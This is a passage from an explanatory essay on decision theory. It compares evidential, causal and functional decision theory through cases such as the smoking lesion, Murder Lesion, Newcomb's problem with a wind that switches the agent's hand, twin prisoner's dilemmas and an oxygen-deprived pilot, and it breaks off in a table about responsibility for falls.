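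This is a good objection to cases where the lesion promotes CDT, but a lesion could also damage reasoning in more ordinary ways, such as by making people forget distant risks when they weigh pros and cons. Susan might then have the same beliefs and desires as a healthy person and still reach a different decision. EDT and CDT both specify what someone with her beliefs and desires should decide, but she could make a mistake working it out.

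*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) also makes the act depend on which of two procedures the agent runs, one for people who like smoking and one for people who don't. In its model, the lesion determines which one runs by determining whether the agent likes smoking. Whether the agent gets cancer doesn't depend on the procedure's output, so FDT recommends smoking to an agent who likes it. FDT still recommends taking only one box in Newcomb's problem, because the prediction there does depend on the output.

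Finally, the lesion might move Susan's hand directly. If her hand always reaches for a cigarette whatever she decides, she can't avoid smoking and no advice can help. If the lesion takes over only sometimes, advice about her decision can help. Suppose it moves the hands of three quarters of the people who have it, which gives Susan a 15% chance of smoking after she decides not to. If an involuntary cigarette is as pleasant as any other, deciding to smoke is worth 0 and deciding not to is worth -10 + 0.15 × 10 = -8.5. The lesion doesn't influence her decision, so her decision is no evidence of whether she has it. Under both EDT and CDT, she should decide to smoke.

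### Murder Lesion

In 2007, the philosopher Andy Egan described a case in which a lesion affects both an agent's decision and how well she carries it out. Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival. A hit would be very good for her and a miss very bad. She has been practising and thinks she would probably hit. But she knows of a lesion that tends to cause both murder attempts and bad aim at the critical moment, and most people who shoot have it.

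Suppose a hit is worth 10 to Mary, a miss -30 and not shooting 0, and that she will miss if she has the lesion and hit if she doesn't. If her credence that she has the lesion is q, shooting is worth 10 - 40q, which is better than not shooting when q is below 25%. Suppose her credence is 85% conditional on shooting and 5% conditional on not shooting. Under EDT, q is 85%, so shooting is worth -24 and she shouldn't shoot. Under CDT, q is her overall credence, which depends on how likely she thinks she is to shoot. If she puts that at 10%, q is 13%, so shooting is worth 4.8 and she should shoot. Egan thought CDT's advice was plainly bad.

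Joyce replied in 2012 that a causal decision theorist should use all her evidence before she acts. Mary's inclination to shoot is evidence about the lesion, so she should not act on her initial credences.

| Credence that she will shoot | Credence in the lesion | Value of shooting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 4.8 |
| 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 50% | 45% | -8 |

Mary becomes more inclined to shoot at 10%, where shooting looks good, and less inclined at 50%, where it looks bad. Her deliberation settles at 25%, where shooting and not shooting are worth the same. On Joyce's view, she is then indifferent and may do either.

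Joyce's reply may not satisfy the many people who think that Mary should not shoot, rather than that it makes no difference whether she does. She also can't remain indifferent if she picks shooting, because once she is sure that she will shoot, her credence in the lesion rises to 85% and she has a strong reason to put the gun down. Schwarz discusses the same instability in another of Egan's cases, Psycho Button, where pressing a button would be a sign that the agent is a psychopath and would be bad for her if she is one. He considers the idea that the agent ought to end up in a state of indecision, and that decision theory primarily recommends such states rather than acts. But Mary will still either shoot or not, and this idea gives her no reason to do one rather than the other.

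*Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* also denies that Murder Lesion is a counterexample to CDT. Even Ahmed, who has devised counterexamples of his own, concludes in *Smokers and psychos* (2010) that Egan's cases add nothing to whatever case Newcomb's problem already makes against CDT. His conclusion is plausible for anyone who objects to shooting only because most shooters miss. That objection treats the act as evidence about Mary's brain, and people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem have already rejected such reasoning.

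Critics have used Murder Lesion against FDT too, but *Cheating Death in Damascus* argues that FDT gives the right verdict once the case is correctly specified. How the lesion works makes a difference. If it makes Mary hate her rival, she can allow for her hatred before she decides. If it makes her finger pull the trigger whatever she decides, then deciding to shoot isn't a sign of the lesion. In that case, if her credence that she has the lesion is 13%, both EDT and CDT would recommend deciding to shoot, considering only her own aims.

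### Treating a decision as an intervention

Susan and Mary both face a correlation between what they decide and a condition they can't influence. In 1994, Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour suggested that an agent treat her options as interventions, so that she can use the evidentialist's formula and still get the causal theorist's advice. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern explains that the formula stays the same, but the agent conditions on a genuine decision instead of on the act.

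The argument relies on the *causal Markov condition*, a standard assumption of causal modelling. Under this condition, two things are probabilistically independent unless one causes the other, they share a common cause, or they have a common effect that we already know about. An intervention comes from outside the causal model, so it shares no cause with the lesion. If Susan's decision to smoke is an intervention, it gives her no evidence about whether she has the lesion. Even under EDT, smoking then has a value of 0 and not smoking has a value of -10.

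But Susan may believe that the lesion does influence her decision, just as someone facing Newcomb's predictor has good reason to think that her choice is predictable. Stern describes how an interventionist can reply that a choice is genuine only if it is causally independent of the other factors in the problem, and that the standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. So Susan should decide what to do on the assumption that she is intervening, even if she thinks this very unlikely. On this view, people who take one box and people who take both can agree that an agent should maximise conditional expected utility, but they disagree about what counts as a choice.

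Stern finds two gaps in Meek and Glymour's argument. One arises when the agent already knows about an effect of her decision. Suppose an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Underweight babies have better prospects if their mothers smoked, because otherwise the likely cause is a genetic condition. Say one baby in ten has the condition, which always causes low weight, and smoking causes low weight in half of the others. An underweight baby then certainly has the condition if its mother doesn't smoke, but the probability is only 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18%, if she does. Under EDT, she therefore has a reason to take up smoking even if she treats her decision as an intervention, although smoking can't remove a genetic condition.

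The other gap is that an agent's credence in one thing can depend on another even when the two are causally independent. Suppose the walker thinks two hypotheses about herself and the weather are equally likely. On the first, there is a 90% chance that she will decide on the ledge and a 1% chance of a gust. On the second, the chances are 10% and 9%. On both hypotheses, her decision and the wind are independent, and her overall credence in a gust is 5%. But if she decides on the ledge, she has reason to put 90% of her credence in the first hypothesis, which lowers her credence in a gust from 5%, at which she should go inland, to 1.8%, at which she should take the ledge.

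Stern's remedy is to count a choice as genuine only if the agent is equally likely to choose each option immediately before she settles what to do. If both hypotheses gave the walker a 50% chance of deciding on the ledge, her decision would not be evidence for either, and her credence in a gust would stay at 5%. Stern argues that a strong enough constraint of this kind would close both gaps.

Stern acknowledges that this requirement may seem too strict, because people's genes and upbringing already dispose them towards some choices, and he doesn't settle whether to accept it. If a lesion made Susan even slightly more likely to smoke, the requirement would imply that she had no genuine choice. We could still use the theory to advise her, but only by setting aside the influence she was worried about.

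### When earlier facts settle the decision

Instead of setting aside the possibility that outside facts determine an agent's act, Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, gives it a weight. His procedure for evaluating an option has four steps:

1. Identify the facts that your decision doesn't affect. These include the past, the laws of nature and future events that have no causal connection with your decision.
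2. Suppose that you take the option while all these facts stay as they are. The value of the outcome is the option's "real value".
3. If these facts rule the option out, it has no real value. Evaluate the option on the assumption that they leave it open.
4. Average the option's real value over what the unaffected facts might be, using your credences on that assumption.

Suppose you are certain that the unaffected facts determine what you will do. Then they leave an option open only if you are going to take it. Assuming that it is open amounts to assuming that you take it, so the procedure gives the same value as EDT. If you are certain that they leave all your options open, the assumption adds nothing to your beliefs and the procedure gives the same value as CDT. In general, the value of option A is

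U(A) = w × (EDT value if the facts determine the act) + (1 - w) × (CDT value if they don't).

The weight w is your credence that the facts determine whether you do A, given that they leave A open. It can therefore differ between options.

Suppose Susan feels no craving and thinks it 50% likely that facts beyond her influence determine whether she will smoke. If they do, she thinks there is a 32% chance that they make her smoke, which is the share of smokers in the population. Her credence that they determine her act, given that they leave smoking open, is then (0.5 × 0.32) / (0.5 × 0.32 + 0.5), or 24%. The corresponding credence for not smoking is 40%. Using the EDT and CDT values from before, smoking is worth 0.24 × (-15) + 0.76 × 0 = -3.6, and not smoking is worth about -7.1, so she should smoke. If her credence that such facts determine her act were above about 67%, she should not smoke.

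Kment's main evidence for the theory comes from cases that Ahmed devised against CDT. In one of them, you can either raise your arm or keep it down. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the actual laws of nature, makes it inevitable that you will keep your arm down. Each option is a bet on P, with these payoffs:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
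| Raise your arm | $10 | -$1 |
| Keep your arm down | $1 | -$10 |

You are certain that determinism is true, so the past and the laws fix everything that happens. You are also certain that you can't influence the past or the laws. If c is your credence in P, the standard version of CDT values raising your arm at 11c - 1 and keeping it down at 11c - 10. Raising your arm is better by $9 whatever c is, so CDT recommends it.

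But if determinism is true, P is true exactly when you keep your arm down, so you are certain to lose $1 if you raise it and win $1 if you don't. Ahmed concludes that you should keep it down, and Kment agrees. Since you are certain that the unaffected facts determine your act, Kment's theory uses the EDT values, -1 for raising your arm and 1 for keeping it down. CDT goes wrong by giving weight to the top left cell, which you know to be impossible.

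Joyce defends CDT's advice in a variant where you are highly confident, but not certain, that determinism is true. He argues that if determinism is true, you don't really face a choice, so you should compare the options on the assumption that it is false. On that assumption, P doesn't depend on what you do, and you should raise your arm. Kment is not convinced that you lack a real decision when earlier facts settle what you do, since they might do so by settling what you decide.

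He also describes a bet that makes Joyce's advice look reckless. Betting on determinism wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting on indeterminism loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 if it is false. If you are 99% confident of determinism, the first bet has an expected value of $990,000. But if you consider only the case where determinism is false, you will bet on indeterminism to win $1. The interventionist's advice to set aside cases where you aren't intervening seems to have the same problem.

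Sandgren and Williamson suggest a smaller change to CDT, in which the agent disregards any outcome of an option if she is certain that getting it would break a law of nature. In Ahmed's case, this removes the $10 for raising your arm and the -$10 for keeping it down, so you should keep it down. Kment then adds a coin tossed yesterday, with a 40% chance of heads. You win $1 for raising your arm if P is true or the coin landed heads, and $1 for keeping it down if P is true and the coin landed tails. You could win or lose on either option without breaking a law, so there is nothing to disregard. Their theory recommends raising your arm here, because it gives weight to wins that depend on P being true. But if determinism is true, P is false whenever you raise your arm, so you can win only with heads. Your chance of winning is 40% if you raise it and 60% if you keep it down.

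Kment's theory also has surprising consequences. In one of his examples, you can assert or deny a deterministic law, and you want only to state a truth. You give a credence of 60% to the law being true and the past making you deny it, 10% to the law being true and the past making you assert it, and 30% to the law being false and nothing determining what you do. To evaluate asserting the law, you leave out the 60%, because asserting isn't open to you in that case. That gives a credence of 0.1 / 0.4 = 25% that you would be right. To evaluate denying it, you leave out the 10%, which gives 0.3 / 0.9 = 33%. So the theory implies that you should deny a law you are 70% confident is true. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, but many people will probably see it as a reason to doubt the theory.

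Another objection to Kment's theory comes from Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable and you think there is a 50% chance that the million is in the box. If you are certain that earlier facts make one of your choices 99.99% likely without fixing it, the theory agrees with CDT that taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. If you are certain that they fix your choice, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. A tiny difference in how strongly the past influences you therefore reverses the theory's advice. Kment replies that we should expect this if we evaluate each option on the assumption that it is open, because only facts that fix the choice can rule an option out.

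The objection is weaker for someone who is unsure whether earlier facts determine her choice, because her weights change gradually with her credence, as Susan's do. But it is still odd that a lesion with a 99.99% chance of making Susan smoke should count so differently from one that is certain to, when Susan could never tell from experience which one she has.

### The demon at the junction

Kment's theory covers agents whose decisions may be inevitable. Something could also be waiting to stop an agent from making a particular decision. Schwarz imagines that you are at a junction while a demon monitors your brain, ready to strike you down as soon as it detects that you are about to decide to turn left. Harry Frankfurt used a similar device in 1969 in an argument about moral responsibility.

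The only decision you can make is to turn right. But suppose you are rational, have good reason to turn left and don't know about the demon. Schwarz says we should predict that the demon will strike you down, not that you will turn right. To predict this, we need to count turning left as one of your options, even though you can't decide on it. We then have to give up the principle that rational agents always choose the best of their options. A second demon makes the conflict clearer. When it notices that you are forming a decision to turn left, it makes you decide to turn right, and vice versa. If turning left is the better option, good reasoning will lead you to decide to turn right.

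Schwarz is inclined to exclude these cases rather than give up either principle, by restricting decision theory, much as Hedden does, to agents with full control over their decisions. The restriction is reasonable if decision theory is meant to connect what an agent believes and wants with what she decides, because the demon breaks that connection. The restriction doesn't imply that the agent reasoned badly.

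However, an agent can have full control over her decisions and still suspect that she lacks it. Her suspicion seems to be a reason against deciding to turn left, but EDT and CDT leave it out of the value of that decision, just as they left Black out of the value of Brenda's decision to ford the creek. The restriction doesn't help here, because there may be no demon and she may have all the control the restriction requires. Mullen proposed counterfactual options for this kind of case.

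### The pilot who may be short of oxygen

A demon prevents a decision, but damage to an agent's reasoning can lead her to the wrong decision even when every decision is still available to her. In an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, a pilot calculates that she has enough fuel to reach a distant airport, then notices that she is flying high enough for thin air to impair her thinking. People short of oxygen often feel clear-headed, so she can't settle whether she has made a mistake by relying on her confidence or checking the sums again.

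Suppose reaching the distant airport is worth 10 to her, landing at a nearby one 8 and running out of fuel -90. These are the walker's numbers, so she should fly on only if she is at least 98% confident that she has enough fuel. When her mind is clear, a calculation with this result is correct 99.5% of the time. When she is short of oxygen, it is correct only 60% of the time. If h is her credence that she is short of oxygen, the calculation supports a confidence of

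0.995 × (1 - h) + 0.6 × h = 0.995 - 0.395h.

This falls below 98% when h is above about 4%. On this approach, even a small suspicion is enough reason to land nearby.

David Christensen defends this kind of caution. He argues that the pilot should set aside her own reasoning about the fuel and ask how far someone in her condition could rely on it. He concedes that if she is thinking clearly, the fuel gauge and the distance do support flying on, and she is giving them less weight than they deserve.

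Other philosophers think she should believe what the fuel figures support. The altitude doesn't affect how much fuel is in the tank, and if her calculation was correct, she had good grounds for her conclusion. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio has argued that someone in this position can still know her conclusion even though it is unreasonable to keep believing it as before, because a habit of ignoring such warnings would lead her to make mistakes at other times. This explains what is wrong with a pilot who flies on and arrives safely. But it gives a pilot little guidance during the flight, since one whose calculation is wrong will also think she has good grounds.

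A compromise would let the pilot be confident that she has enough fuel while doubting that her evidence supports this confidence. Sophie Horowitz objects that this combination is usually irrational. The pilot would have to think, "I have enough fuel, but my evidence probably doesn't show that I do." If she flew on, she would have to regard a safe arrival as good luck.

EDT and CDT can't settle this dispute, because both start from the agent's credences and the dispute is about what her credences should be. But they can take account of her inclinations. If a lack of oxygen makes pilots overconfident, a pilot's strong urge to fly on is evidence that she is short of oxygen. She can notice the urge and allow for it before she decides, as Susan can with her craving.

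Christensen's approach has a difficulty of its own, because a lack of oxygen can also impair the pilot's judgement of how reliable she is. She might work out that h is 1% when her evidence supports 20%. If she tries to correct that mistake, she has to rely on the same impaired judgement. She can partly avoid this problem by asking a controller on the ground to repeat the calculation, or by following a rule she adopted before take-off, such as landing at the nearest airport whenever she has flown above a certain height without extra oxygen. With the rule, she doesn't need to do the arithmetic, but she still has to read the altimeter correctly and remember that the rule applies.

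## Predictors, copies and a body that does not follow the decision

A lesion or a shortage of oxygen affects a decision from outside the agent's reasoning. A predictor or a copy works through the same reasoning as the agent, so it tends to reach the same result. Functional decision theory (FDT) and its forerunner, timeless decision theory, start from this connection between the agent's decision and the predictor's or copy's result. Both theories separate the computation that produces a decision from the body that carries it out, so they can allow for cases where wind or damage keeps the body from following the decision.

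### The calculation and the calculator

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) describes two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that are about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every transistor in both. You know that the answer is either 669186 or 669168, but you haven't worked out which.

For each screen, you should give each number a probability of 50%. But you should not give a probability of 25% to the screen in Mongolia showing 669186 while the one on Neptune shows 669168, because two working calculators can't show different answers to the same multiplication. An ordinary causal diagram can't represent this correlation, because the causal Markov condition implies that once you know the complete physical state of both machines, your remaining uncertainty about one screen should be independent of your remaining uncertainty about the other.

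Yudkowsky therefore adds a node to the diagram for the result of the multiplication itself. What each screen shows then depends on two things:

Mongolian display = f(result of 678 × 987, state of the Mongolian calculator)

Neptunian display = g(result of 678 × 987, state of the Neptunian calculator)

The extra node represents your uncertainty about a piece of arithmetic. He does not claim that numbers physically affect transistors. Physical influences act on the machines, so the chance that radiation strikes a circuit is a separate uncertainty about each display. Suppose radiation makes each calculator show the wrong number 1% of the time. If the Mongolian screen shows 669186, you should be 99% confident that this is the product and about 98% confident that the screen on Neptune shows it too. But if you learn that radiation has scrambled the Mongolian display at random, you can't infer anything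 from its number about the product or the screen on Neptune.

An agent's decision can have a node of the same kind. Yudkowsky imagines Andy, a mind running on a computer, who faces Newcomb's problem. The predictor copies Andy at 7 a.m., runs the copy through the choice, and fills or empties the opaque box according to what the copy does. Andy chooses at 8 a.m. Unless radiation strikes a circuit, his choice must match the copy's, just as the two calculators' answers must match. Bob, a causal decision theorist who has watched a thousand such games, relies on this link to predict what every other player will find in the box. On his own turn, he evaluates his options as if the link did not apply to him. Yudkowsky asks why Bob should think he is a special case.

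*Functional Decision Theory* puts the difference in terms of what the agent supposes to change. With E for expected value and U for utility, an agent compares her options a by these quantities:

- **CDT:** E(U | do(act = a))
- **FDT:** E(U | do(output of my decision function = a))

In this version of CDT, the agent intervenes on what her body does, whereas under FDT she intervenes on the output of the function she is computing. Her body's movement depends on that output, and so does anything else that reflects the same function, such as a copy or an accurate prediction. The wind doesn't depend on the output, so its probability stays the same. The walker at the fork has no predictor to consider, so FDT gives the same result as CDT applied to decisions.

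*Functional Decision Theory* illustrates the difference between predictors and lesions with a CDT agent who is offered two binding commitments. She would eagerly commit to taking one box if she could do so before the prediction, because that would cause the predictor to fill that box. She would refuse to commit to not smoking, because that would not help prevent the cancer.

### Newcomb's problem in a wind

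The standard calculations for Newcomb's problem assume that the agent takes the boxes she decides to take. Suppose instead that the predictor is perfect, but a wind, independent of her decision, switches her hand's movement with probability e. When it does, an agent who decided on one box takes both, and one who decided on both takes only the opaque box.

If the predictor foresees only the decision, an agent who decides on one box will find it full. She gets $1,000,000 if her hand obeys and $1,001,000 if the wind switches it. An agent who decides on both will find the opaque box empty, and gets $1,000 or nothing. The values are

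deciding on one box = (1 - e) × 1,000,000 + e × 1,001,000 = 1,000,000 + 1,000e

deciding on both = (1 - e) × 1,000 + e × 0 = 1,000(1 - e).

Deciding on one box is better however strong the wind is. The wind affects only who gets the extra $1,000, and this effect benefits the agent who decided to leave that money behind.

Now suppose that the predictor has a perfect weather forecast as well as a brain scan, and fills the box according to what the hand will do. An agent who decides on one box and slips then finds the opaque box empty, and one who decides on both and slips finds it full:

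deciding on one box = (1 - e) × 1,000,000 + e × 1,000 = 1,000,000 - 999,000e

deciding on both = (1 - e) × 1,000 + e × 1,000,000 = 1,000 + 999,000e

If the predictor foresees what the agent actually does, deciding on one box is better as long as e, the chance that her body does the opposite of what she decides, is below one half. With e at 10%, deciding on one box is worth $900,100 and deciding on both is worth $100,900. If the predictor foresees only her decision, the values are $1,000,100 and $900. EDT gives the same figures as FDT in both versions if the agent conditions on her decision.

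A CDT agent treats the contents of the box as settled. She gets whatever is in the opaque box in any case, since both movements take it. The other $1,000 comes only if her hand takes both boxes, which has a probability of 1 - e if she decides on both and e if she decides on one. Deciding on both therefore has an edge of

1,000(1 - e) - 1,000e = 1,000(1 - 2e),

whichever kind of predictor she faces. At 10% the edge is $800. It disappears when e is one half and then reverses, because in a strong enough wind the best way to take both boxes is to decide on one.

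| Better decision | e below one half | e above one half |
|---|---|---|
| FDT, predictor foresees the decision | one box | one box |
| FDT, predictor foresees the movement | one box | both boxes |
| CDT, either predictor | both boxes | one box |

An agent cannot tell from a predictor's track record alone which version of the problem it faces. Suppose the predictor was right about what 90% of past players took. If she read every decision correctly and the wind caused all the errors, deciding on one box is worth $1,000,100. If there was no wind and she misread one brain in ten, it is worth $900,000. To apply FDT, an agent needs to know what causes the errors as well as how common they are.

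### Twins and an unsteady hand

In the prisoner's dilemma between twins, two agents who reason in exactly the same way sit in separate rooms and each press a button to cooperate or defect. Each twin gets $1,000,000 if the other cooperates, plus $1,000 if she herself defects. So if both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem with the twin in place of the predictor.

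Under CDT, both twins defect, because neither can affect what the other does and defecting always brings $1,000 more. Under FDT, a twin asks what their shared reasoning should conclude. If it favours cooperating, both cooperate and she gets $1 million, so she cooperates.

Suppose that the twins are Ann and Beth, and that Ann's hand presses the wrong button with probability e while Beth's is steady. If both decide in the same way, their expected winnings are:

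| | Both decide to cooperate | Both decide to defect |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1,000,000 + 1,000e | 1,000(1 - e) |
| Beth | 1,000,000(1 - e) | 1,000 + 1,000,000e |

Ann's figures are the same as those of the agent whose predictor foresees only her decision. Ann's slips hardly matter to her, but they can cost Beth a million. If each considered only her own winnings, Ann would want them both to decide to cooperate at any value of e, but Beth would want this only if e is below 49.95%.

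If each twin knows whose hand is unsteady, they no longer start from the same information and might decide differently. If neither knows, each should average the two rows. Deciding to cooperate is then better by 999,000(1 - e), so they should decide to cooperate unless the slip is certain. If both hands can slip, independently of each other, the expected winnings are the same as with a predictor who foresees the movement, and deciding to cooperate is better when e is below one half.

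A slip also changes what an onlooker can infer about one twin from the other's act. Suppose he thinks it 80% likely that the twins will decide to cooperate, and knows that 5% of the time a gust pushes Ann's hand onto the "defect" button whatever she has decided. If he sees her press it, his credence that both twins decided to defect should rise from 20% to 83%. If he then learns that a gust pushed her hand, it should fall back to 20%, because he can no longer infer anything from the movement about Ann's decision, or therefore about Beth's. Ann herself has no reason to conclude from her slip that Beth has defected.

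This depends on the wind producing the same movement whatever Ann decided. If the wind instead made her press the opposite button to the one she chose, and the onlooker knows it did, he can infer from her pressing "defect" that she decided to cooperate. He should then expect Beth to have cooperated.

### Who controls the distant copy?

Nate Soares, one of FDT's two originators, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith have debated whether an agent in such a case controls what her copy does. Carlsmith imagines two identical programs in distant, identical rooms, each with a whiteboard. Whatever one writes, the other writes too. If you are one of them and want certain words to appear on the distant board, you need only write them on your own. Carlsmith regards this as a real though very strange form of control.

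Soares agrees about exact copies, but only because he thinks the word "you" then refers to both of them. In more ordinary cases, he holds that a person's decision algorithm controls events in both places, and that this algorithm is much smaller than the person. Suppose two people play a game in which each does best if they hunt a stag together. Both notice this, do the same short calculation and choose the stag. The calculation governs both choices, but neither player controls the other. If each had to draw a picture to make a child laugh, the pictures would differ, because they would depend on much more of each person than that calculation does.

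Carlsmith replied that he identifies with his whole self. If his algorithm were also running in a squid-like creature ten light years away, he would still feel as though he controlled something far away. He suspected that the rest of the disagreement was about how best to talk.

The wind example gives some support to Soares's description. A gust that jogs one writer's pen marks only that writer's board, unless the same gust blows in both rooms. So the distant board follows the computation that normally moves your arm, not the arm's movements themselves. "I control what my copy writes" is therefore true only to the extent that you are that computation.

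Soares also has a method for dealing with imperfect predictors. He divides the problem into a case where the predictor has reasoned correctly about the agent and a case where any success is luck. For example, a predictor who reasons correctly 95% of the time and otherwise guesses by tossing a coin is right 97.5% of the time. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box gains $999,000 when she reasons correctly and loses $1,000 when she guesses, so its average advantage is

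0.95 × 999,000 - 0.05 × 1,000 = $949,000.

A predictor who is simply 97.5% accurate gives the same result. Soares says that CDT, EDT and FDT agree on how to combine the cases and on what to do when the prediction is a guess, so any disagreement must be about the case where the predictor reasons correctly. In that case, he thinks it makes no sense to imagine the prediction failing to match the choice. With these payoffs, taking one box is better if the predictor reasons correctly more than one time in a thousand.

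The same division explains the results for the wind. When the predictor foresees only the decision, deciding on one box gains $999,000 in calm air and $1,001,000 in a gust. When she foresees the movement, deciding on one box gains $999,000 in calm air and loses $999,000 in a gust.

The method is more contentious when the agent already knows what the predictor did. In a case from Derek Parfit, a driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if he expects her to pay him $1,000 on arrival. He is very good at telling whether she will. Once she is in the city, paying gains her nothing, and under both CDT and EDT she would keep the money. Soares argues that if the driver reasoned correctly, "I am in the city and don't pay" can't happen. A traveller who imagines not paying should therefore imagine herself left in the desert, so she should pay.

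Carlsmith raised a possible reply. The traveller can see that she is in the city, so if she now keeps the money, the driver did not reason correctly about her, and everyone agrees that she should keep it in that case. Soares answered that this wrongly treats the driver's reliability as something she controls. He added that an agent who reasons this way would pay in advance to turn herself into one who pays the driver. Carlsmith also doubted that one can always redescribe a percentage of accuracy as a mixture of perfect reasoning and guesswork, and Soares agreed that one can't.

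### Supposing that a function gives a different answer

An FDT agent has to ask what would happen if her decision function gave an output it does not give. A function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so this is like asking what would happen if 678 × 987 were 669168. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that nobody has explained how to assign probabilities under such a supposition.

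One worry, which also arose for the program that always outputs "low", is that if a false supposition implies anything, an FDT agent could conclude both that the opaque box would be empty if FDT recommended two boxes and that it would be full. Schwarz adds that an agent who makes the supposition while remaining certain of basic arithmetic no longer has coherent probabilities, because basic arithmetic rules the supposition out. It is also unclear whether FDT would still give the same answers to other problems if it gave a different answer to this one. If not, it may recommend an act here because of the benefits of a different act in another problem.

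*Functional Decision Theory* concedes that the theory's main drawback compared with CDT is that it lacks a satisfactory account of how to reason from impossible assumptions. For now, the agent receives a diagram showing what depends on her function's output, just as a CDT agent receives a causal diagram. The paper argues that people manage such reasoning in practice. Mathematicians, for instance, reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction.

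That example helps only with claims whose truth is still unknown. Yudkowsky relies on the same distinction when he says that people can reason coherently about Fermat's last theorem being false until they have proved it. An agent who is still deliberating doesn't yet know her own output, so she may be in a similar position. But an agent who has used FDT many times is almost certain that she will take one box, and she still has to compare that with taking both.

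Schwarz suggests a simpler supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem." This could be true, since some possible agents do choose A. "Chooses" would have to mean "decides on", because otherwise an agent who decided on A but whose hand was switched by the wind would count as the wrong kind. The supposition then gives the same values for windy Newcomb, because if the agent were of a different kind, a predictor who scans her brain would have found that. It also works for a copy made from her. It gives a different result for a stranger on another planet who happens to run the same function, because the stranger would be the same even if the agent were of a different kind.

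FDT does include the stranger, and Schwarz thinks this leads to bad advice. Suppose a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So under FDT he should have children, although his decision can't affect whether he was born. An agent who followed CDT would have a much better life. Since the man already exists, it is hard to see why he should make himself miserable for a benefit he cannot lose, though an FDT defender might answer that he exists only because of such reasoning.

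### Which processes run the algorithm

The philosopher William MacAskill has objected that it is often unclear whether a physical process is running a given algorithm. Damage makes the problem worse. Suppose a calculator's screen has a fault that turns every final 6 into an 8. The same circuits can be described either as multiplying correctly and displaying the result wrongly, or as correctly computing a slightly different function.

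What an FDT agent should do could depend on how we describe the agents. Imagine two robots in the twins' dilemma, one of which has crossed wires, so that its body always does the opposite of what its program selects. If we count the wires as part of the damaged robot's body, the two robots run the same function. The intact robot should then defect, because its twin will cooperate if it defects and defect if it cooperates, so defecting gets it $1,001,000 and cooperating gets it nothing. If we count the wires as part of the damaged robot's algorithm, the two robots run different functions. If the intact robot then treats its twin's act as independent of its own, it gains only $1,000 by defecting. A $5,000 fee for defecting would make cooperation better under the second description but not under the first.

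A defender of FDT can answer that how we label the wires doesn't matter, because one robot's function is still the reverse of the other's, so a change in one output goes with a change in the other. *Functional Decision Theory* likewise leaves open what computations ultimately are.

A predictor also does not need to run the agent's exact algorithm. Yudkowsky imagines one that simulates Andy in a million rooms with walls of every colour except green, the colour of the real room. If 999 in every 1,000 simulated Andys take one box, the predictor can be 99.9% confident that the real Andy will too, because the colour of the walls has little to do with the choice. Yudkowsky represents such a predictor by an arrow from Andy's computation to the prediction, with a probability of error, though he admits this is somewhat ad hoc.

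These answers work well when the damage has a simple, known effect, as crossed wires do. They are weaker in a case like the pilot's shortage of oxygen. Her impaired reasoning may agree with a clear-headed colleague's about the weather and disagree about the fuel, with no rule for when they agree. To use FDT, the colleague would need to know how the pilot's conclusion would change if his own did. A probability of agreement measured from past flights would not be enough, since it might reflect only their shared training or their use of the same fuel gauge. MacAskill's objection therefore leads back to Schwarz's, because saying how far a damaged process still depends on a function requires the account of supposition that FDT lacks.

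### Controlling what it is rational to believe

Defenders of CDT need to explain why control over a predictor or a copy seems so real. Gallow (2021) offers an explanation in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, using a case in which two boxes, Lefty and Righty, contain the same amount of money. Each box contains $100 if a reliable predictor foresaw that you would freely choose Lefty, and $10 if she foresaw that you would freely choose Righty.

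EDT values Lefty at 100 and Righty at 10, so you should take Lefty. Under CDT, each box is worth

100 × (your credence that you will take Lefty) + 10 × (your credence that you will take Righty),

and you have no reason to prefer either. As you lean towards Lefty, it becomes rational to expect $100, and as you lean towards Righty, it becomes rational to expect $10. Gallow argues that this creates an illusion. You control what it is rational for you to believe about the money, but you have no control over the money. A friend who had looked into both boxes would see that you had nothing to gain by choosing one over the other.

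Under FDT, you should decide on Lefty, because the prediction depends on the function that produces your decision. A gust of wind would not change this. If one pushed your hand to Righty after you had decided on Lefty, you would still find $100 there, and you should expect to. FDT and CDT agree about this and about what people who decide on each box usually find. They disagree about whether the link between the decision and the money is a reason to decide on Lefty.

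Gallow also describes the reverse case, where you control an event but not what it is rational to believe about it. This can happen with foreknowledge, which he defines as information about the future that future events have caused. Suppose a trustworthy oracle has seen the walker arrive at the hut tonight. Whichever route she leans towards, she should remain confident that she will arrive, even though her arrival depends on her walking there.

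## Whether the agent chose what happened

When a gust throws the walker off the ledge, whether she controlled her fall is a separate question from whether she caused it, intended it, chose it or is answerable for it. In ordinary talk, people easily confuse these questions. They move from "she chose the ledge" to "she chose what happened to her", and then to "she has only herself to blame".

Rough definitions are enough to separate them:

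- She caused the fall if something she decided or did helped to bring it about.
- She intended it if falling was her aim or a means to her aim.
- She chose it if she settled on it in preference to an alternative.
- She controlled it if whether and how it happened depended on what she wanted.
- She is answerable for it if other people can fairly ask her to justify it, and blame her if she can't.

Suppose four people end up in the sea on different days, and each time a lifeboat crew has to risk rough water to fetch them. Rosa knows there is a 1% risk of a gust on a cliff ledge, accepts the risk, and the wind blows her off. Peter takes the inland path, but a freak gust carries him over the cliff. Julia decides to jump off the ledge into the sea for a bet, but a gust throws her in before she moves. Ned also decides to jump for a bet, but the decision frightens him so much that his legs shake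 and he loses his footing.

| | Rosa | Peter | Julia | Ned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused the fall | Yes, with the wind | Only by being there | Only by being there | Yes |
| Intended it | No | No | Intended a jump | Intended a jump |
| Chose it | Debatable | No | Chose a jump | Chose a jump |
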